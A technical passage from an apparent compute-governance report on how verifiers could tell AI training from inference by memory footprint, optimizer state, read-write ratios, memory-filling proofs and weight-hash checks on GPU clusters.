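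The evidence on quality comes from small models. Gal and colleagues trained reversible versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 772 million parameters. Compared with the standard versions, the smaller model had a slightly higher final validation loss (2.91 against 2.90) and the larger had a lower one (2.62 against 2.70). They also converted a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 50.4% to 49.0%.

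*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) scaled the method to a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a single server with eight GPUs. This shows that the method can run at that size, but not how much quality it loses, because there was no standard model for comparison and the largest stage froze the expert weights and trained small added matrices instead. Shravan trained the first model, with 2 billion parameters, without reversibility because it fitted in memory and ran faster. An operator would have to accept a slower and less proven design to save memory that ordinary recomputation mostly saves already.

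### Reserved memory and lasting caches

Inference servers also make the contrast between stored activations and the key-value cache harder to see. vLLM, a widely used serving program that grew out of Kwon and colleagues' work, reserves most of the chip's memory when it starts. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives the default as 90%, covering weights, activations and cache together. vLLM then allocates all its cache blocks at once, according to its *prefix caching* documentation. SGLang's *Server Arguments* gives a default memory fraction of 0.9 for SGLang, a rival program.

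With these settings, the 70B example on two H200s would occupy about 254 GB from the first minute. The weights take 141 GB, which leaves space for roughly 340,000 tokens of cache. A counter of occupied memory would give the same reading with no users as with hundreds, so it would not show the cache growing. A training job that filled the same 254 GB would also produce that reading.

The cache can also remain in memory after a request ends. Serving programs divide it into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, and *InferScale* (2026) describes how they reuse the blocks when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Under the policy in vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, unused blocks stay until the program runs out of free ones, and it then removes those that have gone unused the longest. The blocks for instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation can therefore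 stay in memory for as long as customers keep arriving. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) notes that other engines discard an inactive user's cache and rebuild it when the user returns. This is a form of recomputation, and it makes a chatbot service do extra prefill.

Compression has also made the formula for cache size less reliable. SGLang can store the cache at one byte per number, which halves its size. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. This takes about 0.07 MB per token in BF16, less than a quarter of what the smaller 70B example needs. To infer the number of users from the cache size, a verifier would have to know the model, the number format and the eviction policy.

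### The order and number of reads

How often the chip reads its stored data distinguishes training from inference better than how much it stores. In training, the chip reads each saved activation once after the forward pass, or a few times if several calculations share it. In inference, it rereads the key-value cache for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer requires about 500 reads of every entry from the prompt. A service that only classifies documents generates almost nothing and hardly rereads its cache, so the number of reads alone would not distinguish it from training.

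The order in which the chip reads the model's weights would still distinguish training from inference. In decode, the chip runs through the layers from first to last for each token, then starts again at the first. Prefill does the same for each batch of prompts. In training, the chip runs through the layers from first to last and then back from last to first. For a model with three layers, A, B and C, inference reads the weights in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, while training reads them in the order A, B, C, C, B, A. Recomputation, offloading and reversible networks all keep the backward pass, because the chain rule requires the gradient of a later layer before that of an earlier one. Some permitted work also includes a backward pass, such as using gradients to find which words in a prompt most influenced an answer, but it is rare enough that an operator could declare it.

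To record this order, an instrument has to log which memory addresses the chip reads and when. HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so an outside probe has no convenient wire to tap, and the recorder would have to be part of the chip, most naturally in its memory controller. Common on-chip counters report totals, such as memory occupied or bytes moved, and a power meter can't detect addresses.

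A record of memory addresses would also need some interpretation. Kwon and colleagues' method scatters the cache across memory in small blocks, so the order of its addresses means little. But a server normally keeps its weights in one place, so repeated sweeps through them would be easy to recognise. These sweeps would be harder to recognise in training systems that fetch weights from other chips just before using them, because those systems load each layer's weights into the same temporary space.

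Offloading to main memory would give the verifier a better view, because the data would cross the PCIe link, which lies outside the chip's package, where the verifier could attach its own probe. Traffic on the link wouldn't by itself prove training, since inference servers also use main memory. *Memory Offloading for Large Language Model Inference with Latency SLO Guarantees* (2025) describes moving part of a model there, and NVIDIA's *Enable SGLang Hierarchical Cache (HiCache)* describes keeping a second pool of cache entries there. But activations go out during the forward pass and come back once, in reverse order, within the same training step, whereas a stored conversation comes back when its user does, which may be an hour later and may happen several times. Even if the operator encrypted the link, the size and timing of the transfers could reveal much of this difference.

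## Memory for gradients and optimizer state

A chip discards activations within a fraction of a second and can recompute them. The optimizer's running averages last for the whole run, and rebuilding them would mean repeating the training that produced them. They also take up several times as much memory as the weights used for inference, so they are an obvious target for a verifier.

### What Adam stores

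When a new gradient g arrives, Adam updates its two running averages, m for the gradients and v for their squares, and then changes the weight:

m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Developers set β₁ and β₂ slightly below 1, so old gradients fade slowly. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formulas leave out a correction that Adam applies in the first steps.

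Adam needs both the running average of the gradient (m) and that of its square (v) to distinguish a steady gradient from one that keeps changing sign. If a weight's gradient is 4 at every step, m settles at 4 and v at 16, so m/√v is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate each time. If the gradient alternates between 4 and −4, v still settles at 16 but m stays close to zero. With β₁ at 0.9, the weight moves by only about a twentieth of the learning rate at each step.

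The optimizer also needs a more precise copy of each weight than the forward pass does. BF16 can represent 3 and about 3.016, but nothing in between. If the weight is 3 and each step adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 3 each time, so the weight is still 3 after a thousand steps. A four-byte copy accumulates these small changes, and the chip rounds it to BF16 for the next forward pass.

*ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way of splitting training data structures among chips, added these items up:

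| Item | Bytes per parameter | 70B example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a two-byte format | 2 | 141 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 141 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 282 GB |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 282 GB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 282 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,130 GB |

Serving the same model in BF16 takes only the 141 GB in the first row, plus the key-value cache. The 8 to 1 ratio explains why, in the example *ZeRO* starts from, standard software could not train a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters on a 32 GB chip, even though its weights take only 3 GB. The weights, gradients and optimizer state together take 24 GB, before any activations.

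Developers still use this count, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts it as its convention. Two-byte arithmetic does not lower it, because training entirely in four-byte numbers needs no second copy of the weights and so also takes 16 bytes per parameter. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that mixed precision almost halves memory use, but with Adam that saving has to come from the activations.

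Training a mixture of experts takes 16 bytes for every parameter, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with Adam would therefore take 25.6 TB, about 23 times as much as the dense 70B example, although each token would need less than 300 billion FLOP, compared with 420 billion for the dense model. The ratio of training memory to serving memory is still 8 to 1, because a server also has to hold all the experts.

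### Optimizers that store less

Adam's two averages take up 8 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and developers have found several ways to shrink them. The simplest is to store each average in fewer bits. Eight-bit versions of Adam divide the averages into small blocks and keep one scaling factor per block, which reduces the averages to slightly over 2 bytes per parameter.

Adafactor, one of two memory-saving optimizers that *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* describes, stores only row and column totals of the squared gradients. It estimates each entry as its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the row and column totals are both 3 and 6, and the grand total is 9. The estimate for the last entry is 6 × 6 / 9 = 4, which is exact, though estimates usually aren't. For an 8,192 by 28,672 feed-forward table in the 70B example,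 Adafactor stores 36,864 totals instead of 235 million averages. It can also run without the average of the gradients, which leaves almost no state.

Muon stores the average of the gradients but, unlike Adam, not the average of their squares. Before each update, it transforms the table of averaged gradients so that no single direction dominates the change, which takes some extra matrix arithmetic. The method works only for tables of weights inside the layers, so developers usually use Adam for the token tables.

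GaLore projects each gradient table onto a smaller one and keeps Adam's averages only for the smaller table. At a rank of 1,024, the averages for the 8,192 by 28,672 table shrink to an eighth of their size. GaLore also has to store the projection and periodically recompute it. APOLLO projects randomly, which takes less computation, and uses the small averages only to scale the full gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates weights using only the gradient and a learning rate, keeps no averages.

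The next table assumes that each method still uses two-byte weights, two-byte gradients and a four-byte copy of the weights.

| Method | Averages, bytes per parameter | Total, bytes per parameter | 70B example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, four-byte averages | 8 | 16 | 1.13 TB |
| Adam, two-byte averages | 4 | 12 | 0.85 TB |
| Muon, with Adam for the token tables | about 4 | about 12 | 0.86 TB |
| Adam, one-byte averages | about 2 | about 10 | 0.71 TB |
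| GaLore at rank 1,024 | a little over 1 | a little over 9 | 0.66 TB |
| Adafactor without an average of gradients | near 0 | about 8 | 0.56 TB |
| Plain SGD | 0 | 8 | 0.56 TB |

Some of these savings have no downside for the operator. DeepSeek stored both of Adam's averages in BF16 when it trained DeepSeek-V3 and reported no observable loss of quality, though it kept the gradients in four bytes, which offsets half of the saving. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2 (2025), a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion total parameters. Developers choose Muon mainly because it tends to reach a given loss with less computation, so the memory saving is a by-product.

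The methods that save more memory are backed by weaker evidence at large scale. Google trained its 11-billion-parameter T5 model with Adafactor in 2019, but the original pretraining comparisons for GaLore and APOLLO went up to only about 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Kimi K2's total. Plain SGD generally trains transformers much worse than Adam does. An operator that used one of these methods to hide a frontier run would risk an expensive run on a method with little large-scale testing.

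The last 8 bytes can shrink too. A program can update each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then free the gradient, provided it doesn't need to add up gradients over several micro-batches. Memory then has to hold only one layer's gradient at a time, which is 1.7 GB in the 70B example. If the operator could also do without the high-precision weights, training would need little more than the 2 bytes per parameter that inference needs. Training therefore requires only the weights and a short-lived gradient, although keeping optimizer state is good practice.

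### Splitting the state among chips

Operators have a much easier way to reduce the memory on any one chip, which is to use more chips. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip holds a full copy of the model and its optimizer state and works on its own part of the batch. *ZeRO*, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, removes the duplicates in stages. With N chips, the memory on each one is:

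- 4 + 12/N bytes per parameter if the chips split the optimizer state
- 2 + 14/N if they also split the gradients
- 16/N if they split the weights as well

According to *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), splitting the optimizer state and gradients across chips cuts memory use up to eightfold without extra communication. In ordinary parallel training, chips already add up their gradients and distribute the total, so each chip sends about twice the gradient's size in data. When the state and gradients are split, each chip receives only the total for its own share of the weights, updates those weights and sends them to the others. These two transfers together move as much data as the one they replace.

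The 70B example needs the last version, because 2 bytes per parameter would fill an H200 by themselves. The next table compares a training run with an inference service in which each pair of chips holds one copy of the model:

| | 64 H200s | 1,024 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Training: state per chip | 17.7 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Training: share of each chip's HBM | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Training: state in the whole cluster | 1.13 TB | 1.13 TB |
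| Inference: weights per chip | 71 GB | 71 GB |
| Inference: weights in the whole cluster | 4.5 TB | 72 TB |

Training holds eight times as much data per copy of the model as a service does, but it needs only one copy, while the service keeps many. On 1,024 chips, the service stores 64 times as much as the training run, before counting activations or the key-value cache. A verifier would therefore be wrong to expect training to use more memory, either on a single chip or across the cluster. Some operators keep several copies of the training state to reduce traffic between distant chips, but they don't have to.

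### What total memory can show

Total memory is more useful as a limit on what a cluster could train. Holding 16 bytes per parameter takes nine H200s for the 70B example and 182 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not counting activations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its computing power, because developers might otherwise split a large run among many small sites.

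Existing proposals for computing thresholds show why a memory limit might help. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes its proposed agreement under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of HBM, just enough for the full training state of the 70B example. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 32 years to train that model on 15 trillion tokens. But an operator with hundreds of unregistered clusters could keep a full copy at each one and combine the results occasionally. A lower limit on memory would force the operator to split each copy across sites, which would then have to exchange data far more often.

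A limit on HBM alone would be easy to get around. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version of Adam that keeps the four-byte weights and both averages in the server's main memory. The chip sends its gradients to the server's CPU, which does the update and sends back the new two-byte weights. On 64 chips, the 70B example would send 2.2 GB per chip in each direction, which takes about 35 milliseconds over a 63 GB/s link. A step on a million tokens takes about 17 seconds at 40% of peak, so the transfers hardly slow it down. Other systems keep the optimizer state on solid-state drives, so a verifier has to count main memory and fast storage as well as HBM.

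Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* takes all three into account. It proposes dividing a data centre into pods, each with only enough HBM, other fast memory, fast storage and outside bandwidth to serve a model up to a fixed size. Its example is a model the size of Anthropic's Fable, which it estimates at 6 trillion parameters. The weights would take 12 TB at two bytes each. If the pod had another 12 TB for the cache, it could hold the Adam state of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, or about 3 trillion with an optimizer that needs only 8 bytes per parameter. That limit is consistent with the proposal's aim of preventing training beyond the current frontier, but it would not stop smaller runs.

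Other proposals would inspect the memory's contents. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes putting a small component under the HBM stacks, where it could observe memory traffic directly and authenticate snapshots. Both require extra hardware that the verifier and the operator can trust.

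### Filling the spare memory

An operator could also train inside a genuine inference service. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this evasion, among others, by running training as a second process on whatever capacity the declared inference leaves spare. If two H200s serve the 70B example with 50 GB of cache in use, 91 GB remains, enough for the Adam state of a 5.7-billion-parameter model.

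Several researchers have proposed removing that space by making the operator fill it with data the verifier chooses. One proposal appears in *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, an informal research note whose author warns that it probably contains major errors. In its simplest version, the verifier sends random data to fill 99% of memory and later asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a chip that returns all of it had almost no room for anything else. But at the note's rough figure of 0.1 GB/s between verifier and chip, sending 99 GB takes over 16 minutes.

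The verifier can instead send a short seed, which the chip expands into the data with a slow calculation. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and sets a deadline too short for recomputing them. *Memory Wipes* reports tests of this approach by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Each stored value is a hash, a scrambled summary, of earlier values, so producing one from scratch requires computing many others first. Amodo assumes that a reply takes at most one millisecond. The server processor it tested could compute 40,900 hashes in that time, so Amodo designed the calculation to require at least 65,536 hashes to recover a missing value.

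This protection makes filling slow, because most of the values the chip computes are too easy to recompute and have to be thrown away. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB took 4.4 billion usable values but 9.1 trillion hashes, which would have taken the server processor 61 hours. Splitting the memory into sections with shorter chains of hashes made filling much faster. Amodo now estimates 43 minutes for the HBM and main memory of one compute tray in NVIDIA's GB200 system. Filling the tray's 15 TB of drive storage could take over 24 hours, because a 1 TB test drive sustained only 160 MiB/s.

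The proof also has to cover every device at once, or the operator could move secret data from one device to another ahead of the verifier. Network connections make this harder to guarantee. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya estimates that a server takes 70–200 nanoseconds to read its own main memory and 1–2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. A verifier could in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network. The alternative is to disconnect the servers during the test.

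How much training a successful proof rules out depends on the fraction of memory it misses, because sharding lets an operator combine small leftovers. For 1,024 H200s, with 144 TB of HBM in total:

| Memory not covered | Across the cluster | Largest model whose Adam state would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 TB | 450 billion parameters |
| 1% | 1.4 TB | 90 billion parameters |
| 0.005% | 7.2 GB | 450 million parameters |

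These are upper limits, since training also needs working space. With 1% of its memory free, each chip has 1.4 GB. The 70B example's state would take 1.1 GB, leaving too little room for the weights of a single layer, which take 1.7 GB and which the chips normally collect before using them. The operator would have to divide each layer among several chips, which would require much more communication between them. Still, 99% coverage is less reassuring for a large cluster than for a single chip.

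*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes a 95% threshold for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores. The attempts are inference, so an operator could run them on declared chips and compute the updates at a secret site. The essay assumes that secret sites might hold about 5% of an operator's chips, so hidden work on another 5% would add little. To check coverage, the verifier would rerun a sample of declared requests, measure how much memory they need and compare the total with the cluster's capacity. The author knew of no prototype that reached the threshold, but later judged that one was probably workable.

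Keeping spare memory full during normal service would burden honest operators, because serving programs would lose the cache entries they keep for reuse and the chips would have to repeat the prefill. When traffic surges, the server needs room for new cache entries immediately, and when traffic falls, the chip has to rebuild the verifier's data. The research note's goal is to at most double the time or memory the permitted work needs, apart from a fixed startup overhead. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The research note also suggests that it might be simpler to put the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where American and Chinese technicians would set up each chip together.

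Occasional wipes would interfere less with the service. The operator fills all the memory, passes the test and reloads the approved model. This erases any hidden training state. The operator could restore it from a copy kept elsewhere, but a limit on outside traffic can make that slow. The essay considers 100 KB/s close to the minimum for serving text from a rack. At that speed, restoring the weights and averages of the 70B example would take 98 days. A small expert model of 3 GB would take only about 8 hours, so the essay calls for wipes every few minutes. Amodo's wipe takes 43 minutes, which makes that impossible. One wipe a day would take up about 3% of the service's time, but the operator could still send in 8.6 GB between wipes, nearly three such experts.

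## Repeated weight writes and the ratio of memory reads to writes

An operator can split the optimizer state among many chips or keep it outside HBM, but at every update the chips still have to read, change and write back both the optimizer state and the weights. Inference never updates either. In *Managed-Retention Memory* (2025), Microsoft researchers Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues note that a deployed model's weights change only when the operator replaces the whole model.

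### One update, byte by byte

Suppose the chips keep gradients in four bytes, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3. For each parameter, an Adam update then moves 30 bytes:

| Item | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 4 |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 |
| High-precision weight | 4 | 4 |
| Two-byte weight for the next forward pass | 0 | 2 |
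| Total | 16 | 14 |

For the 70B example, that comes to 2.1 TB. The update needs very little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth sets its speed. If one H200 could hold all this data, the update would take 0.44 seconds. When 512 chips share it, each moves 4.1 GB in 0.86 milliseconds.

Adding chips shortens the update, but it shortens the forward and backward passes just as much. The share of time that the update takes depends on the batch size. The update moves 30 bytes per parameter, and the passes need 6 FLOP per parameter for every token in the batch, so the number of parameters cancels out. For H200s running at 40% of peak speed:

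update time / time for the two passes ≈ 412 / tokens in the batch

The update adds 5% to the time with a batch of 8,192 tokens, but only 0.04% with a million. It takes longer in mixtures of experts because it covers every expert. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the percentage is about 33 times higher, or 1.4% with a million tokens.

These figures limit what single-chip experiments can show. In Gargiulo's recordings, the update was the clearest sign of training, but each recording lasted five seconds and every training recording contained at least one complete update. At 40% of peak throughput, an H200 can train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 41,000 tokens in five seconds, so an update lasting about 50 milliseconds would add at least 1% to the time. A large run on hundreds of chips would have updates of under a millisecond, several seconds apart. The recordings are good evidence that a meter can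 detect long, frequent updates, but they don't show whether it can detect short, rare ones.

### Reads and writes in decode, prefill and training

A verifier could also compare how much a chip reads with how much it writes. In decode, nearly all the traffic is reading. Suppose a service is answering 64 users with the 70B example, and each conversation is 8,192 tokens long. To generate one more token for everyone, the chips read 141 GB of weights and 172 GB of key-value cache. They write one new cache entry per user, or 21 MB in all:

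313 GB / 21 MB ≈ 15,000

With a single user, the ratio of reads to writes would be about 440,000 to 1, because the chips would read all the weights to produce one cache entry. As the number of users grows, the ratio would fall towards 8,192 to 1, because the chips would read 8,192 old entries for each new one.

The figure of 15,000 assumes that intermediate results stay in the processor's on-chip cache. For 64 tokens, one layer produces about 18 MB of them, which fits in the H200's 50 MB cache. But weights also pass through that cache and may push some intermediate results out to HBM. If all of them went to HBM, the chips would write 1.4 GB per step and the ratio would fall to about 220 to 1.

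During prefill, one layer produces 2.3 GB of intermediates for a prompt of 8,192 tokens. This is far more than the on-chip cache can hold, so the chip has to write them to memory. Training writes them too, then writes their gradients and adds each weight gradient to a running total.

| Work on the 70B example | Read | Written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step for 64 users, intermediates on chip | 313 GB | 0.021 GB | 15,000 to 1 |
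| Decode step for 64 users, intermediates in HBM | 314 GB | 1.4 GB | 220 to 1 |
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens | 324 GB | 183 GB | 1.8 to 1 |
| Forward and backward pass on 8,192 tokens | 1,113 GB | 648 GB | 1.7 to 1 |
| Adam update | 1,130 GB | 988 GB | 1.1 to 1 |

The estimates for prefill and training are rough, because large matrix products reread some of their inputs and good software merges steps to avoid writing some intermediate results. Still, the ratios for decode and training differ by a factor of at least a hundred, while those for prefill and training are almost the same.

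Published figures for decode also show reads dominating, although they come from calculations and simulations rather than measurements on working servers. Legtchenko and colleagues give a ratio of over 1,000 to 1, comparing tens of gigabytes of weights and cache read with a new cache entry of at most a few megabytes written. The 70B example has a higher ratio partly because its entry is only 0.33 MB. In *FlashAccel* (2026), a design study for a new kind of inference hardware, each chip writes at most 276 MB of new cache per second during decode. The 64-user service above would need three H200s, each writing about 320 MB per second.

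According to a Hot Chips conference talk cited in *HBFSim* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), about 93% of the bytes of a trillion-parameter model are read-only. *HBFSim* itself estimates that read-only data accounts for 40–50% of memory traffic when the Kimi K3 model works with a million tokens of context. Neither number is a read-write ratio, because the rest of the traffic includes users' private caches, which the chips also read far more often than they write. A verifier would want measurements from real memory controllers before choosing a threshold.

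### Making updates rarer

An operator can write the weights less often by adding up gradients over more micro-batches before each update, which is called gradient accumulation. In the earlier network with a single weight of 3, the two training examples gave gradients of 4 and −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, updating after each example takes the weight to 2.6 and then to 2.88. Adding the gradients first and updating once takes it to 2.8. The second method writes the weight half as often, but it computes the second gradient at 3 instead of 2.6, before the network has learned from the first example.

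During accumulation, the chips still rewrite data on the scale of the weights. In the 70B example, the running total of gradients takes 282 GB at four bytes per gradient, and the chips read and rewrite it for every micro-batch. Gargiulo recorded gradient accumulation as ordinary training, but chose the number of micro-batches so that a whole cycle fitted into five seconds. Those recordings therefore do not show how well the method would work with an update every few minutes.

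How far the operator can usefully increase the batch size depends on how much each extra token improves the gradient. A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training data, and quadrupling the batch halves the random error. While the noise is large, doubling the batch lets the run reach the same loss in half as many updates, with the same total data. Once the estimate is accurate, enlarging the batch further changes the direction of the update very little.

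The critical batch size marks this transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained about 400 language models and found that this equation described the trade-off fairly well:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model:

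critical batch size = 0.0471 × (minimum tokens)^0.462

For a run with a minimum of 15 trillion tokens, the result is about 58,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 118 million tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model tested had 3.3 billion parameters. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports the general pattern, finding that the number of updates needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on model size.

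Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of that reached with smaller batches after 2 billion tokens of continued training. They measured it by training saved copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at different batch sizes. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them in two stages, they trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and reached a slightly better loss. An operator training from scratch would therefore need frequent updates at the beginning, even if it could make them rare later.

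### The price of one update per minute or per hour

The equation from *Power Lines* also implies a minimum number of updates, which is the minimum number of tokens divided by the critical batch size. For 15 trillion tokens, that is about 127,000 updates, however large the batches. If the operator keeps its chips busy between updates, the length of the run is:

time for the minimum tokens + 127,000 × interval between updates

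At one update per minute, the second term is 88 days. At one per hour, it is 14.5 years, and buying more chips doesn't reduce it. For the 70B example at 40% of peak speed:

| H200s | Time for the minimum tokens | One update per minute | One update per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.9 years | 8.1 years | 22 years |
| 512 | 360 days | 448 days | 15.5 years |
| 4,096 | 45 days | 133 days | 14.6 years |

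The compute required rises in the same proportion. With 512 chips, updating once per minute takes 25% more compute, which a determined government could easily accept. With 4,096 chips, it triples the compute required, because each minute of work produces a batch of 231 million tokens, about twice the critical batch size. Hourly updates would make a secret frontier run pointless on any of these clusters.

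These figures assume AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Newer optimizers make better use of large batches. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, they report that models trained with Muon or a related optimizer, SOAP, kept their quality with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas those trained with AdamW got worse. If the 70B model in the example could be trained with batches that large, 512 H200s would need to update its weights only once every three and a half minutes.

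Even with Muon, larger batches may make the model worse. For a model with 30 billion parameters, tripling the batch from 25 to 75 million tokens barely changed the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (74.0 against 73.7), but the score on a harder version fell from 58.2 to 55.6. Khona and colleagues also explain why mixtures of experts may suit large batches. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert receives only about 3% of the batch, so its gradients stay noisy for longer and extra data remains useful. The dense example does not have this advantage.

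The choice of optimizer therefore affects how hard it is to hide updates, and research on optimizers may make it easier still. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that AdamW needed more data than Muon and that this gap did not shrink as batches grew. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers at every batch size and trained small models on 1.7 billion tokens each. SOAP did best with batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million, behind Shampoo, an older, related optimizer.

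In another experiment, Dang and colleagues enlarged the batch sixteenfold partway through a run, which raised the loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 of about 85 million directions removed up to 59.5% of the increase in the short term. Much of the harm from infrequent updates may therefore come from a small fraction of directions, and a better optimizer might repair it. Each direction is a combination of many weights, so frequent updates in a few directions could still require writing to much of the memory.

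The critical batch size may be a poor guide to some modern runs. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) studied a popular schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of the run. During that phase, larger batches eventually needed less data than smaller ones to reach the same loss, the reverse of the usual relationship. The 88 days in the calculation above could therefore be too high for an operator with a good training recipe. A verifier should treat one update per minute as practical and expect intervals of several minutes to become practical too.

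### Permitted writes

Ordinary inference services also write weights. Loading the 70B example writes 141 GB. Many services keep one base model and swap in LoRA adapters for different customers. A rank-16 adapter on every table of the 70B example has about 207 million weights and takes 0.4 GB, and a busy server may swap adapters many times an hour. Servers that run mixture-of-experts models can copy heavily used experts to other chips to balance the load. One expert in one layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 44 million weights, so copying one expert in each of its 58 expert layers writes 2.6 GB at one byte per weight. Chips that generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning also receive new weights from the training chips.

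In all these cases, the chip copies weights that already exist elsewhere, whereas an optimizer update produces values that no earlier file contains. If the operator declares its models and adapters in advance, a verifier can compare new weights in memory with the declared files. A declared file could come from secret training on other chips, but the comparison would still show that this chip had only copied it.

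### Counting writes or checking the weights

A counter of bytes written would be simpler to build than a check on the weights, but it would mostly measure intermediate results. With a batch of a million tokens, training the 70B example writes about 79 TB during the forward and backward passes and 1 TB during the update. At 40% of peak speed, each H200 would write about 75 GB per second in training and 63 GB per second in prefill. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so an operator could plausibly describe the training as prefill.

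The counter is more useful for chips that only run decode. Many large services already run prefill and decode on separate chips. In *FlashAccel*, a decode chip writes at most 988 MB per second, including cache entries that arrive from the prefill chips. A chip declared as decode-only that wrote tens of gigabytes per second would need an explanation. Any threshold for flagging chips would have to allow for intermediates that spill into HBM.

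Checking that the weights stay the same avoids most of these problems. The verifier records a hash of the approved weights and later asks for a new hash of the same region of memory. Reading 141 GB takes two H200s 15 milliseconds at full bandwidth, so even one check a minute would use little of their time, provided they can compute the hash quickly. Checking a random sample of the weights takes less time. If an update changes at least 1% of the stored weights, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.004% chance of missing all the changes. Some updates may change fewer, because rounding to two bytes hides small changes. Detecting a run that trains only a few layers would require the full hash.

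Making updates rare also does not hide training from a verifier who compares the weights before and after. An operator who kept the weights unchanged between daily checks could make only one update a day, so 127,000 updates would take almost 350 years. The operator could instead restore the approved weights before each check. Copying 141 GB over the links of two H200s takes at least 1.1 seconds, so to prevent this, the verifier would have to check without warning and require an answer in less time than that. Restoring the weights from a spare copy in HBM would be faster, but the copy would take up another 141 GB.

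The check's main weakness is that it covers only the approved weights, so an operator could leave those alone and train a second model or an adapter elsewhere in memory. The check is much stronger when combined with a proof that the remaining memory is too full for hidden training. It also needs a trustworthy way to read the memory, which the operator's own software cannot provide. With both in place, unchanged weights would be better evidence than a low write count, because a legitimate service has no reason to fail the check except when it loads a model, which the operator can declare.

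### Memory that resists rewriting

Hardware could also enforce the restriction. Inference makes little use of HBM's ability to withstand constant rewriting, so several groups want to replace some of the HBM with memory that is denser or cheaper but tolerates less rewriting. Legtchenko and colleagues propose memory that holds data for hours or days and writes more slowly, but reads faster and with less energy. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) argues for separate long-term and short-term memories.

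High-bandwidth flash is the closest of these ideas to the market. It stacks flash, the storage used in solid-state drives, beside the processor, as HBM stacks ordinary memory. According to Hu and colleagues, Sandisk and SK hynix introduced an open specification in August 2026, and the first samples should reach customers in 2027. The first generation would hold 512 GB per stack, with at least eight times HBM's capacity for the same price and roughly the same read bandwidth. No parts exist yet, so all performance figures come from specifications and models.

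Flash suits weights that are rarely rewritten, because it handles reads much better than writes. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) puts a typical write at about 100 microseconds and a read at 1–30 microseconds, and notes that read-only weights cause little wear. *SlipStream* (2026) reports that flash cells survive only 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites, and estimates that flash's sustained write bandwidth would be 100 to 1,000 times lower than HBM's.

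For training, wear would be a bigger obstacle than speed. At a thousandth of HBM's bandwidth, 512 chips would need about 0.4 seconds to write one Adam update for the 70B example, which is tolerable when a batch of a million tokens takes 2 seconds. But the minimum of 127,000 updates is more than the cells can survive. The operator could add flash and spread the writes over it. It might also accept shorter storage times. *FlashAccel* assumes that cells last for a million rewrites if they need to hold data for only a few days.

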